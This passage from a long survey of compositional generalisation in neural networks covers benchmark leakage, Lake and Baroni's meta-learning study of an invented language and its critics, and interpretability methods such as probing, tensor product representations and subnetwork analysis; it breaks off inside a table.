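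### Asking for a program instead of an answer

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem "combination leakage". They avoid it by showing a model every example in a small dataset, withholding none, and asking for a Python program that reproduces them all. They judge the model by whether the program uses the parts or merely lists the examples.

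Each input is a string of four letters. The first letter is A or B, the second C or D, and so on, which gives 16 strings. The output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and asterisks. Each letter controls four cells, and switching it to its alternative flips all four. In the simplest arrangement, the first letter controls the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on.

The scoring builds on a definition in Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*. Let K(Z) be the length of the shortest program that produces a set of outputs Z, and K(Z|W) its length when the program also receives descriptions W of those outputs. Then

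compositionality = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The ratio is high when the outputs are complicated on their own but simple to derive from their descriptions. No method can compute the shortest length in general, so Xu and colleagues estimate it from the table of correspondences in the model's program.

A program that has found the rule needs one entry for each of the eight letters, consisting of the letter and its four cells, so its table has size 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that lists all the examples needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every wrong output adds 20 to the size, as if the program had to list that example separately. The score is

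score = 100 × (320 − size) / 280

with limits at 0 and 100. For example, a program with the ideal table and three wrong outputs has size 100 and scores 79.

The table shows average scores for four of the 11 models in the main experiment, over 30 versions of each arrangement.

| Cells controlled by each letter | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
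| One 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| One column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

All four arrangements have the same logical structure, and in each one a model can find a letter's cells by comparing two strings that differ only in that letter. But scores fell as a letter's cells became more scattered in the text of the prompt. With random cells, o3-mini made almost no errors but essentially listed the examples, while GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly every output wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better.

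Poor programming does not explain the low scores. When Xu and colleagues described the random arrangement in words, the four models they checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time. But writing a rule and using one may be separate abilities. In a more conventional test, the researchers showed models eight of the examples and asked for the output for a new string. Qwen-Max always answered correctly in the row arrangement, although its programs scored only 46.7. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.7% of the block items right, but its programs scored only 1.9. The two measures were not significantly correlated across models.

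The method therefore removes the problem of exposure by testing whether a model can write a program that states how the parts combine. A model that writes a bad program may still handle new combinations correctly, and neither a good program nor a bad one shows how the model produces an answer when it answers directly.

### Different instructions that do the same thing

Withheld combinations may not be new to a network, even when the task is invented and the network is trained on it from scratch. Cristiano Capone's *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (September 2026) shows how this can happen. Capone trained two networks to pass on rules. The first receives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, and sends a message of eight symbols. The second receives only the message and a new grid, and has to apply the transformation.

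Each transformation is a sequence of one to three operations from a set of 30, such as rotating the grid, sliding all coloured cells to one edge or changing one colour to another. Capone withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations. Training included every operation but none of the withheld sequences, so the split met the usual conditions. He then checked whether any training sequence computed the same transformation as a withheld one. Only 6 of the pairs and 100 of the triples were new by this test.

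Sequences with different names can do the same thing. A quarter turn followed by a half turn equals a three-quarter turn, which is a single operation in the set. Recolouring and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then recolouring. A step may also have no effect. If one step turns every cell of colour 9 into colour 3, a later step that turns 9 into 1 has nothing left to change.

The largest source of overlap was a common way of varying the training data. In each training example, Capone rotated or reflected the grids and shuffled their colours. If P is the training sequence, T the rotation or reflection and s the shuffling of colours, the network actually learned from

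s T P T⁻¹ s⁻¹

which means undoing the changes, applying P and making the changes again. Suppose P slides the cells to the left and then turns green into yellow. After a quarter turn and a change of colours, the same example may show cells sliding up and red turning into blue. A withheld pair that slides cells up and turns red into blue is then already in the training data under another name.

To find such cases, Capone compared each withheld sequence with every training sequence under all eight rotations and reflections and the relevant colour changes. He counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones, excluding grids where an operation had to break a tie. Matching outputs are strong evidence of equivalence but not proof. Even the six new pairs occurred as consecutive steps inside training triples, so he tested composition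 only on the 100 new triples. The networks reproduced the whole output grid for 15.8% or 19.1% of these, depending on how the first network learned. For single operations, the higher of the two figures was 72.3%.

The amount of overlap depends on the operations. In a second set of 17 operations, which included counting and sorting, more than 200 of the 300 withheld triples were new. To prevent overlap, *COGITAO*, the test with visual patterns, requires that none of its 28 transformations be systematically equivalent to a combination of others. That rule covers single transformations, but two longer sequences can still be equivalent if the order of their steps makes no difference.

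### Parts that training never put together

A combination can also be new to different degrees. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (October 2026) separated four degrees of newness using puzzles like Sudoku. Each puzzle is a 6 × 6 grid in which every row and column contains the numbers 1 to 6. It also has two to four extra rules from a set of 49. Under one rule, each number in row 6 is 3 more than the number in the same column of row 1, starting again at 1 after 6.

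The researchers trained small networks with about a million weights. One type of network received a description of the active rules, which used up to four symbols per rule to give its type, direction, position and number. Another received two solved puzzles that followed the same rules. A third received no information about the extra rules and had to rely on the numbers already in the grid. The next table gives the share of puzzles that each type solved completely.

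| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The set of rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Two rules never active together in training | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule, with every pair of its components familiar | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule, with some pair of its components new | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

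The last two rows use the same withheld rules and the same test puzzles. These rules link two columns the way the example above links two rows. In the harder condition, training included links between rows, and other rules supplied the remaining components, but no rule linked columns. In the easier condition, 228 of the rule sets used in training included some other link between columns. This raised the score with descriptions from 34.6% to 79.0%.

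Without such links in training, a correct description was worse than none. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always receives a description never learns to work out the rules from the grid, so it has no other way to solve the task when it cannot interpret the description. Consistent with this, hiding the description in half of the training examples raised the score from 34.6% to 58.8%.

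A learner that represented direction as an independent part of a rule should have managed the harder condition. These networks needed examples in which the parts occurred together, much as models needed several examples of "around right" in SCAN. The study covers one small architecture, so it does not show that large language models have the same limitation. Still, its results show that a description of a test is incomplete if it states only that all the parts occur in training, because it also matters whether they occur together.

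### Models with secret training data

Having seen a combination in pretraining normally helps a model, so possible exposure makes success harder to interpret than failure. If a frontier model fails on a combination it may well have seen, undisclosed training data does not explain the failure. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses this reasoning, acknowledging that its pretrained models may have seen some of the test combinations but reporting that they still did worse on the withheld combinations than on a random split. Failure can have other causes, however, such as the unfamiliarity of a new token in the experiment with T5.

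A high score on a published test with real words shows that a model can do the task, but not that it composed anything new. A model can't have memorised a newly invented word, but it may still know the pattern being tested, because tests like the wug test are widely discussed in print. A model is less likely to have seen a long random sequence of operations, because there are so many possible sequences. COGITAO's 28 transformations give about 17 million sequences of five. Success on a large random sample of these is very unlikely to come from having seen every sequence in the sample, but it could still come from having seen shorter combinations within them, or equivalent sequences.

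Researchers can estimate how much exposure matters by comparing familiar and unfamiliar combinations within one test. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested models that match images with captions on combinations that were fully seen, partly unseen or fully unseen in training. Accuracy fell as novelty increased. For existing tests, they used a public image collection as a stand-in for the training data. Such a stand-in can establish that a combination is common but only suggest that one is absent.

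A current test should therefore report several things besides its main score:

- which text the researchers searched for the test combinations, how many they found and how many they probably missed
- when they created the items, and whether the items were public before the model's training ended
- how well the model handles the same unfamiliar words in familiar roles
- how well a simple program does if it ignores the combination, like the one that gave a fixed rating for each type of adjective
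- whether any training item or worked example is equivalent to a test item under another name
- which smaller combinations within each test item the model has met.

For a model with secret training data, researchers can check the last two only for the examples they supply themselves. They can also give the test to an open model with searchable training text. If the open model is much more accurate on combinations that occur in that text, exposure probably contributes to a high score from the first model too. If there is no difference, exposure is a less likely explanation, but the first model may have trained on far more text, including the test itself.

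## A made-up language given to people and to a network

Most of the tests so far score a network against one correct answer and assume that people would give it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) checked that assumption by giving people and a transformer the same task in a small invented language, so neither could know the words' meanings beforehand. They reported that the network generalised as systematically as people and made similar mistakes, and they presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

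### The language

An instruction in the language is a string of nonsense words, and its meaning is a row of coloured circles. Four of the words stand for colours: "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue and "zup" is yellow. The other three are functions, which act on the words around them. If u stands for a single colour word and x for any string, the rules are:

⟦u fep⟧ = ⟦u⟧ ⟦u⟧ ⟦u⟧  
⟦u₁ blicket u₂⟧ = ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₂⟧ ⟦u₁⟧  
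⟦x₁ kiki x₂⟧ = ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧

Participants never saw these rules. They studied 14 examples and then answered 10 queries, all shown below with R for red, G for green, B for blue and Y for yellow.

| Functions | Study items | Queries and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | dax = R; wif = G; lug = B; zup = Y | |
| "fep" | lug fep = BBB; dax fep = RRR | zup fep = YYY |
| "blicket" | lug blicket wif = BGB; wif blicket dax = GRG | dax blicket zup = RYR; zup blicket lug = YBY |
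| "kiki" | lug kiki wif = GB; dax kiki lug = BR | wif kiki zup = YG; zup kiki dax = RY |
| Two functions | lug fep kiki wif = GBBB; wif kiki dax blicket lug = RBRG; lug kiki wif fep = GGGB; wif blicket dax kiki lug = BGRG | lug kiki wif blicket zup = GYGB; zup fep kiki lug = BYYY; wif kiki zup fep = YYYG |
| Three functions | | zup blicket zup kiki zup fep = YYYYYY; zup blicket wif kiki dax fep = RRRYGY |

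"Zup" has the same role as "jump" in SCAN. It occurs only on its own in the study items, and every query contains it. The last two queries also test productivity, because no study item has more than two functions or four circles. The study items show that "kiki" swaps whole phrases, so the final query works out as:

⟦zup blicket wif kiki dax fep⟧  
= ⟦dax fep⟧ ⟦zup blicket wif⟧  
= R R R Y G Y

A participant can answer "zup fep" by taking "dax fep" and changing the colour. Every other query is more than one such change away from any study item. This makes simple analogy harder but still possible, since a participant could change two colours in a remembered example.

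### How people answered

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and dropped five who failed attention checks. Each participant had a different random assignment of words to colours and functions. They learned the functions one at a time, from two examples each, before studying all 14 items together. The study items stayed on the screen during the test, so participants did not have to remember them. They could choose from six colours, two of which had no word, so they could not find the answer by elimination.

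The 25 remaining participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would give the right two-circle answer 2.8% of the time, even if the participant knew its length. When the answer was longer than any in the study items, people were right 72.5% of the time. They could evidently combine a new word with others after seeing it once by itself, which the recurrent networks in the original SCAN experiment could not do.

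In 24.4% of all errors, people gave one circle for each word, as if the function words were colours too. They might answer "zup fep" with yellow and a second colour. The word "kiki" reverses the order of its neighbours, but in 23.3% of the errors on queries with "kiki", people kept the order of the words, for example answering "wif kiki zup" with green and yellow instead of yellow and green. More than half of all errors were of neither kind.

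The 80.7% is for participants who were paying attention and had learned the examples. Lake and Baroni dropped five participants, then excluded 13% of the remaining answers because the participant had not reproduced the relevant study items within three attempts. Including everyone would probably have lowered the figure.

### Guessing without examples

A second experiment suggests where the errors came from. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without showing them any examples. Eighteen people gave one circle per word, and 23 kept the circles in the order of the words. All but two gave a different answer to every instruction, which fits mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. Seventeen people followed all three patterns throughout.

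People therefore brought expectations to the task. The first language violated two of them, since its function words have no colour of their own and "kiki" reverses the order. People probably made at least some of their errors by falling back on these expectations rather than through carelessness.

### Training on 100,000 languages

Lake and Baroni first trained a transformer on the 14 study items in the ordinary way. It answered none of the queries correctly in any of ten runs, even though they used the test itself to choose the best moment to stop training. They then trained a transformer to learn new languages from examples, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. It works as follows:

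1. A program invents a grammar. From eight words and six colours, it picks four words to stand for colours and three to be functions, and gives each function a random rule that produces a sequence of two to eight parts.
2. The program uses the grammar to generate study examples and queries. Together they make up one episode.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as a single input, and produces a row of circles.
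4. Training adjusts the weights to bring this row closer to a target.
5. The next episode has a new grammar, in which "dax" may be blue or may be a function.
6. At test, the weights are frozen. The network receives the study examples of a new language and has to answer from those.

Because the meanings kept changing, the network had to find them in its input rather than rely on its weights. The researchers thus trained it directly for in-context learning. The network had 1.4 million weights and trained on 100,000 episodes. It also had to reproduce the answers to the study examples, as practice in looking up information.

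Lake and Baroni trained the main version on targets that were correct about 80% of the time, a share chosen to match human accuracy. The rest deliberately contained human-like errors. Half of these errors gave one circle per word, and the other half came from applying the grammar but sometimes swapping the two words that a function acts on. Lake and Baroni also trained an "algebraic only" version on correct targets only.

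### How closely the network matched people

When Lake and Baroni always took the network's most probable answer, the best of ten runs got every query right, and their supplement reports an average of 92.9% across all ten. To compare the best run with people, they instead sampled answers according to the probabilities the network assigned.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
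| Correct on longer answers | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One circle per word, share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Order of words kept, share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's accuracy matches people's much better than its errors do, but one would expect an overall score near 80% given the training targets. The network also tended to do worse on the queries that people found harder, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries.

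For a stricter comparison, Lake and Baroni calculated the log-likelihood of people's answers under each model, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to those answers. A figure closer to zero is better. They compared the networks with symbolic models, which apply explicit rules and, for the first task, had the correct grammar built in. Every model also allowed for random slips, at the rate that best fitted the data.

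| Model | Language with examples | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of colours | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Rules with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Rules with human-like errors | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Network, correct targets only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Network, human-like targets | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| Network trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

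In the first task, Lake and Baroni called one model better than another only if it led by at least 8 points. By that measure, the network with human-like targets and the rules with human-like errors tied. The comparison therefore can't show whether people's answers are more like those of a neural network or those of an explicit grammar that sometimes goes wrong in characteristic ways.

The network trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses about 42 points better than rules with random slips did. Its uncertainty must therefore have matched people's mistakes to some extent, even though it wasn't trained to make them.

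The network's large lead in the guessing task is harder to interpret because it had much more human data than the symbolic model. Lake and Baroni trained the network on the guesses of 23 or 24 participants and had it predict the others' guesses, while the symbolic model had only the three expectations and a rate of slips. The network could also pick up any further pattern in people's guesses, which is an advantage of the method.

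A third experiment, with 22 people, tested how far the network's likeness to people extended beyond this training. People followed mutual exclusivity in 68.2% of their answers, relaxing it when examples contradicted it or when more colours were available. The network trained for both tasks followed it 98.0% of the time, whatever the circumstances. After Lake and Baroni trained a network on these people's answers, the figure was 68.6%. They concluded that the network can capture such nuances but must be trained for the kinds of generalisation it will face.

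### SCAN, COGS and pictures

Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, but without any human data. In SCAN, they shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. "Walk" might mean RUN in one episode and JUMP in the next, and the network had to work out the meanings from ten study examples. At test, the words had their normal meanings, and on the "jump" split one of the ten examples was always "jump" by itself.

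| Test | Ordinary transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

However, shuffling the meanings changes the test, since both the word "jump" and the action JUMP appeared in many combinations during training, though the pairing of words with actions varied. Patel and colleagues' objection to artificial training examples applies here too, because the researchers had decided which words could exchange meanings. In COGS, they sorted words into classes such as common nouns and proper nouns, and shuffled meanings within each class.

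The network got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the three structural cases of COGS. Swapping meanings gives the network practice with new words but not with longer or more deeply nested sentences. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the method works when the new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query does not resemble the study examples. They suggest that suitable episodes could also teach productivity, since the network had handled longer answers in the invented language.

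*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of training to pictures. Each picture is a 10 × 10 grid with one or two coloured objects. In each episode, an object's shape, its colour and whether it has a particular neighbour each determine a different transformation. For example, L-shaped objects might move down, green ones might flip over, and those near a grey diagonal object might grow. Twelve study examples show the three transformations separately and in pairs, and the query requires all three at once. The combinations of three transformations in the test did not occur in training.

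A transformer with 5.7 million weights got 78.3% of the grids exactly right, and averaged 86.7% over four splits. It was not trained to imitate human errors. Leaving the single transformations out of the study examples lowered the average to 75.3%, while leaving out the pairs lowered it to 21.0%. The network was therefore much better at adding a third transformation to familiar pairs than at combining three that it had seen only separately.

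GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored below 3%, but they were given only a prompt, whereas the small transformer had been trained on almost 83,000 episodes of the same kind. A model with 8 billion weights, built for similar puzzles, scored 0.7% at first and 78.2% after further training on the study examples from the test.

General-purpose models also had trouble with the invented language in 2023. GPT-4 averaged 58% when the examples and queries came in order of length, but only 14% when they came in random order. Current models may do much better on both tasks.

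### What the critics found

Woydt and colleagues questioned how new the test languages were. Besides the language given to people, Lake and Baroni had tested the network on 200 validation episodes, each with its own grammar. Woydt and colleagues compared these grammars with the 100,000 from training, ignoring which words and colours they used. In 179 of the 200, the same three functions had already occurred together in training. The network could have learned these sets of functions during training and then needed only to match each word to its function.

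This objection does not apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni kept every renamed version of it out of training. They also tested 26 function rules that never occurred in training, and their best networks applied them correctly more than 99% of the time.

Woydt and colleagues then drew ten answers from the network for every validation query. On the three worst of the 200 episodes, it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. They used the version trained on human-like errors, so some wrong answers are to be expected, but 41% is far below the roughly 80% its training targets would suggest. However, Lake and Baroni report an average of 95.3% across all 200 episodes.

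In the worst episode, one function word ("double" here) doubles whatever comes before it, and another ("triple") triples it. Several study examples show what "triple" does, but only one contains "double". It has the form "dax triple double", and its answer is six circles. The network often treated "double" as if it meant "triple", but this example rules that reading out, because the answer would then be nine circles.

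Woydt and colleagues attribute this failure to the network answering in a single pass, so it cannot test a guess and correct it. They argue that a learner needs to do this to use rules reliably, and they see promise in training language models to reason in steps. People in Lake and Baroni's experiment could check their guesses. They received feedback on the study items, could look back at them during the test, and spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment.

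Woydt and colleagues consider it less serious for a learner to apply a wrong rule consistently than to make erratic errors that follow no rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas found erratic errors in the "algebraic only" network, whose training included no human-like mistakes that could account for them. They kept the original study items but wrote 100 new queries at random, and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 right and always got 25 wrong. On the other 24, its success depended on the assignment, which should make no difference.

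The network correctly answered one query, of the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", for 46% of the assignments. Its accuracy was 62% when the colour that appeared only by itself in the study items was green, and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the study items raised overall accuracy to 64%, so their order mattered too.

The original test included a very similar query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network answered correctly. But the answer to that query is six circles of one colour. The network's wrong answers to the new query also had six circles, but in the wrong order or with the wrong number of each colour. If all the circles had been the same colour, these answers would have counted as correct.

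Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced "fep", which repeats a colour three times, with functions that repeat it some other number of times. The network could learn functions with two to eight repetitions, though less well as the number grew. It failed with one and with nine. The failure with nine could be due to a limit on output length, because no answer in training had more than eight circles, but that can't explain the failure with one. When they trained a new network without any functions that produce four parts, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times.

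A network with a general rule for repetition would handle four repetitions as easily as three or five. The 26 new rules in Lake and Baroni's test don't contradict this finding, because each produced eight parts, a length the network had seen in training. The network could evidently learn a new arrangement only if its length was familiar. None of these tests examined how the network arrived at its answers, though other researchers have traced a circuit in a similar small transformer.

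### People as the standard

Lake and Baroni's critics (Woydt and colleagues; Goodale and Mascarenhas) expect a systematic learner to treat all instructions of the same form alike. Lake and Baroni instead expect it to behave as people do, and people got about a fifth of the answers wrong. The network clearly fails the critics' standard, but most people would too if every mistake counted.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer this by distinguishing competence from performance. Someone with a fully systematic ability can still make a mistake on a particular occasion, for instance because a name in the sentence brings back a bad memory. On this view, human errors reveal little about the ability, and a network that copied them perfectly would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as Goodale and Mascarenhas understand it.

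That reply fits random slips better than the errors people actually made. Many of those errors followed the expectations that other people showed when they had no examples, so they may reflect how people learn a language rather than a lapse in using one. Lake and Baroni take these errors as evidence that people are not purely algebraic.

Human data on the critics' own queries would help settle the matter, but neither critique includes any. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had learned to repeat a circle three and five times would have no trouble repeating it four times, which is very plausible. It is less obvious how people would do on the 25 random queries that the network always got wrong. If people also failed many of them, the network's failures would be much weaker evidence that it differs from people.

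The comparison is also uneven because the network trained on 100,000 practice languages, while people had none but had used a real language all their lives. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the network's training does not resemble childhood, and say they set out to model adult skills, not how adults acquire them.

### Learning the errors from other people

The most direct objection to the claim that the network resembles people is that Lake and Baroni wrote human errors into its training targets. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang removed this step in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (August 2026). Their method starts from a Bayesian model that weights every possible grammar by how probable it was beforehand and how well it explains the study examples. There are far too many grammars to do this exactly, so they trained a transformer to approximate the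 result, using the 100,000 episodes with correct answers from the earlier study.

They then trained the network further on the answers of 166 new participants, who had learned eight other invented languages. Finally, they used it to predict the original participants' answers.

| Network | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
|---|---|
| Human answers only | −1,653.6 |
| Invented episodes only | −466.4 |
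| Best network of 2023, with hand-written errors | −349.2 |
| Invented episodes, then human answers | −343.6 |

The lead over the 2023 network is less than the 8 points that Lake and Baroni required, so the two are about equally good. But this time nobody had specified which errors the network should make. After the second stage, the share of its errors that had one circle per word rose from 10.4% to 44.4%, and the share of its errors on "kiki" queries that kept the order of the words rose from zero to 7.0%. People's shares were 24.4% and 23.3%, so the network learned both tendencies but showed the first more often than people did and the second less often.

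The new result shows that the errors people make in some languages help to predict the errors other people make in another. This is better evidence that the network resembles people than the 2023 match, which depended on errors chosen after looking at the answers the network had to predict. It does not address the critics' findings about consistency. Lake and colleagues chose the eight languages because all five of their first-stage networks had answered every query in them correctly, so the human data include no language on which those networks had failed.

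## Looking inside small networks that pass

Goodale and Mascarenhas concluded from a network's answers alone that it had no general rule for repeating a colour. Researchers can also look for a rule in the network's weights and in its activations, the numbers that its units produce for a particular input. Such representational evidence comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

- Probing: researchers train a separate classifier, or probe, to read some property from the activations.
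- Reconstruction: they propose a structure, build artificial activations from it, and check whether the network still gives the right answers when these replace its own.
- Causal intervention: they change one part of the structure inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Why probing is the weakest

Kim and Lee's probe classified vowel sounds with high accuracy, but this did not show that the models use information about vowel sounds to choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee therefore also had to vary that information.

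A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a word's part of speech correlates with its frequency, so a probe that seems to recognise parts of speech may only recognise common words. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on arbitrary labels. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the resulting measure, selectivity, as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

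Even if a network's activations contain some information, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property considerably above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the network's task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a study in which researchers deleted properties such as part of speech from a network's activations. The network's performance did not necessarily fall much, even when probes had read the deleted property easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in other ways, such as by causal intervention.

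### Fillers and roles

To reconstruct a representation, researchers need a proposal for how a vector (a list of numbers) could hold a structured sentence. Adding up one vector per word is not enough. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), their sum is (3, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so it does not show who is chasing whom.

Smolensky's tensor product representations solve this problem by giving each position a vector too. The elements of a structure, such as "cats", are its fillers, and the positions they occupy, such as subject, are its roles. To combine a filler with its role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products for all the pairs are then added together. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the two nouns give:

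| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Object | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The sums now differ, and one can recover the words from them. In (3, 1, 4, −2), the average of the first two numbers is 2 and the average of the last two is 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or "cats". This calculation is called unbinding, and a simple probe can do it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) built probes directly from the unbinding calculation that worked about as well as trained ones.

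McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, write the general form as

encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a filler's vector, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ stands for the multiplication above. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so a network could have this structure even if its activations look like meaningless numbers. The same vector for "cats" goes into both sentences, which comes close to the shared parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

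### Reconstructing what a network encodes

McCoy and colleagues looked for this structure in small networks they trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In most of these networks, the encoder passes the list to the decoder as a single vector. They chose a set of roles and adjusted the formula until its vectors were as close as possible to the encoder's. They then gave the formula's vectors to the unchanged decoder. Substitution accuracy is the share of lists for which the decoder still gives a completely correct answer.

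For recurrent networks that reverse lists, roles that give each letter's position from both ends scored at least 99.98% in all ten runs, while a single role shared by every letter did poorly. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours, much like Rumelhart and McClelland's three-sound code, did worse than positions in every kind of network, although there were 729 such roles and only 21 positions. A good fit therefore does not come simply from giving the formula more freedom. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant, a single shared role worked well.

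A good fit does not show exactly which roles a network uses, because a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. The formula could also treat "C in third place" as a single unit instead of combining C with third place. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues left out some of these pairs when fitting the formula. If the network represented each pair as an unrelated unit, the formula would place three omitted letters correctly only by chance, one time in six. It did much better than chance for all but one combination of network and task.

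However, the researchers left these pairs out only when fitting the formula, and the networks had already seen them in training. The result therefore shows that the networks represent familiar combinations systematically, but it doesn't show whether they can handle new ones.

### Editing a network trained on SCAN

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a recurrent network trained on SCAN commands. The network had learned the random split, where it scored 98.47%, but not the much harder "jump" split.

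None of the obvious roles worked well, so Soulos and colleagues trained a second network to assign roles instead. It could give each word one of 50 roles or a blend of several. The table shows the substitution accuracy for each kind of role.

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position in a tree | 4.3% |
| Same role for every word | 4.5% |
| Position from the left | 6.7% |
| Position from the right | 7.0% |
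| Position from both ends | 10.7% |
| Neighbouring words | 44.0% |
| Learned, one role per word | 92.4% |
| Learned, with blends | 94.8% |

The role-assigning network reads the whole command, so it could have encoded extra information in the blends. The 92.4% score without blends suggests that this was not the main reason for its success.

The role-assigning network used only 16 roles, and Soulos and colleagues worked out by hand when it used each one. In "jump around left after walk thrice", for example, "after" has role 17, which appears only in commands with "after". The last word before "after" ("left") has role 8, and the last word of the command ("thrice") has role 46. The decoder could use role 17 to determine that the second half comes first, and the word in role 46 to determine how many times to repeat "walk".

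To test whether the decoder uses these parts, Soulos and colleagues edited the encoding of "jump opposite left". They subtracted the product of "opposite" and its role, and added the product of "around" and its role in "jump around left". The output should then change from LTURN LTURN JUMP to LTURN JUMP repeated four times. If a new word changed the roles of other words, as "around" does for "left" here, they updated those roles too.

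Soulos and colleagues could also make several edits in a row. In one example, five edits turned "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" into "look right thrice after walk around right thrice". The network's output grew from 13 actions to 30 and was correct after every edit. They report high accuracy even for long series of edits, though they never replaced "and" or "after".

These edits are good evidence that the network uses the structure, but the structure is more complicated than SCAN's rules. Soulos and colleagues needed 47 conditions to describe how the roles are assigned, and their description matched the learned roles for 98.7% of commands. Some of these conditions draw distinctions that SCAN's rules do not. For example, in a phrase of three or more words following "after", the first word has role 4 if the phrase ends with "around right", role 10 if the phrase contains "thrice"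 along with "opposite" or "around", and role 17 otherwise.

Still, 47 conditions is far fewer than the up to 151,688 entries needed to list every word in every command separately. This helps explain how the network could handle new commands from the random split. It is less clear how it would handle commands unlike those in that split. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the complicated roles may explain why such networks often fail on new kinds of combination. Applying the same analysis to networks trained on the "jump" split would help test this.

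The method does not always find compositional structure. Soulos and colleagues also tried it on four networks that turn English sentences into vectors. For three of them, giving every word the same role fitted nearly as well as the learned roles did, or slightly better.

### Removing part of a task

A network could represent the parts of an input separately but still process them together. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, therefore looked for separate groups of weights that handle different parts of a task. In one task, a network had to find the odd one out among four images. Three showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each whole image with a learned template.

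To tell these apart, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network on the full rule. Most networks scored above 99%.
2. They froze the weights and searched for a small group of them, a subnetwork, that could judge "inside" while ignoring "touching".
3. They tested the subnetwork on sets of images in which the odd one out broke only the "inside" condition, and on sets in which it broke only the "touching" condition.
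4. They removed the subnetwork from the full network and tested what was left on the same images.

If the network handles the two conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" and the rest of the network should do better on "touching". If it has learned only whole templates, neither part should favour one condition over the other.

Lepori and colleagues repeated this with a second condition or with the number of shapes, using two image networks, ResNet50 and a wider version. They also trained a small version of BERT on sentences. One task required a singular subject and a singular verb, and another required a singular noun and a matching pronoun, such as "himself". Both also had plural versions.

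Every subnetwork did better on the condition it was meant to handle, but removing the subnetwork gave mixed results. The table shows where the remaining network's performance differed significantly between the two conditions.

| Task | Condition removed | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 | BERT |
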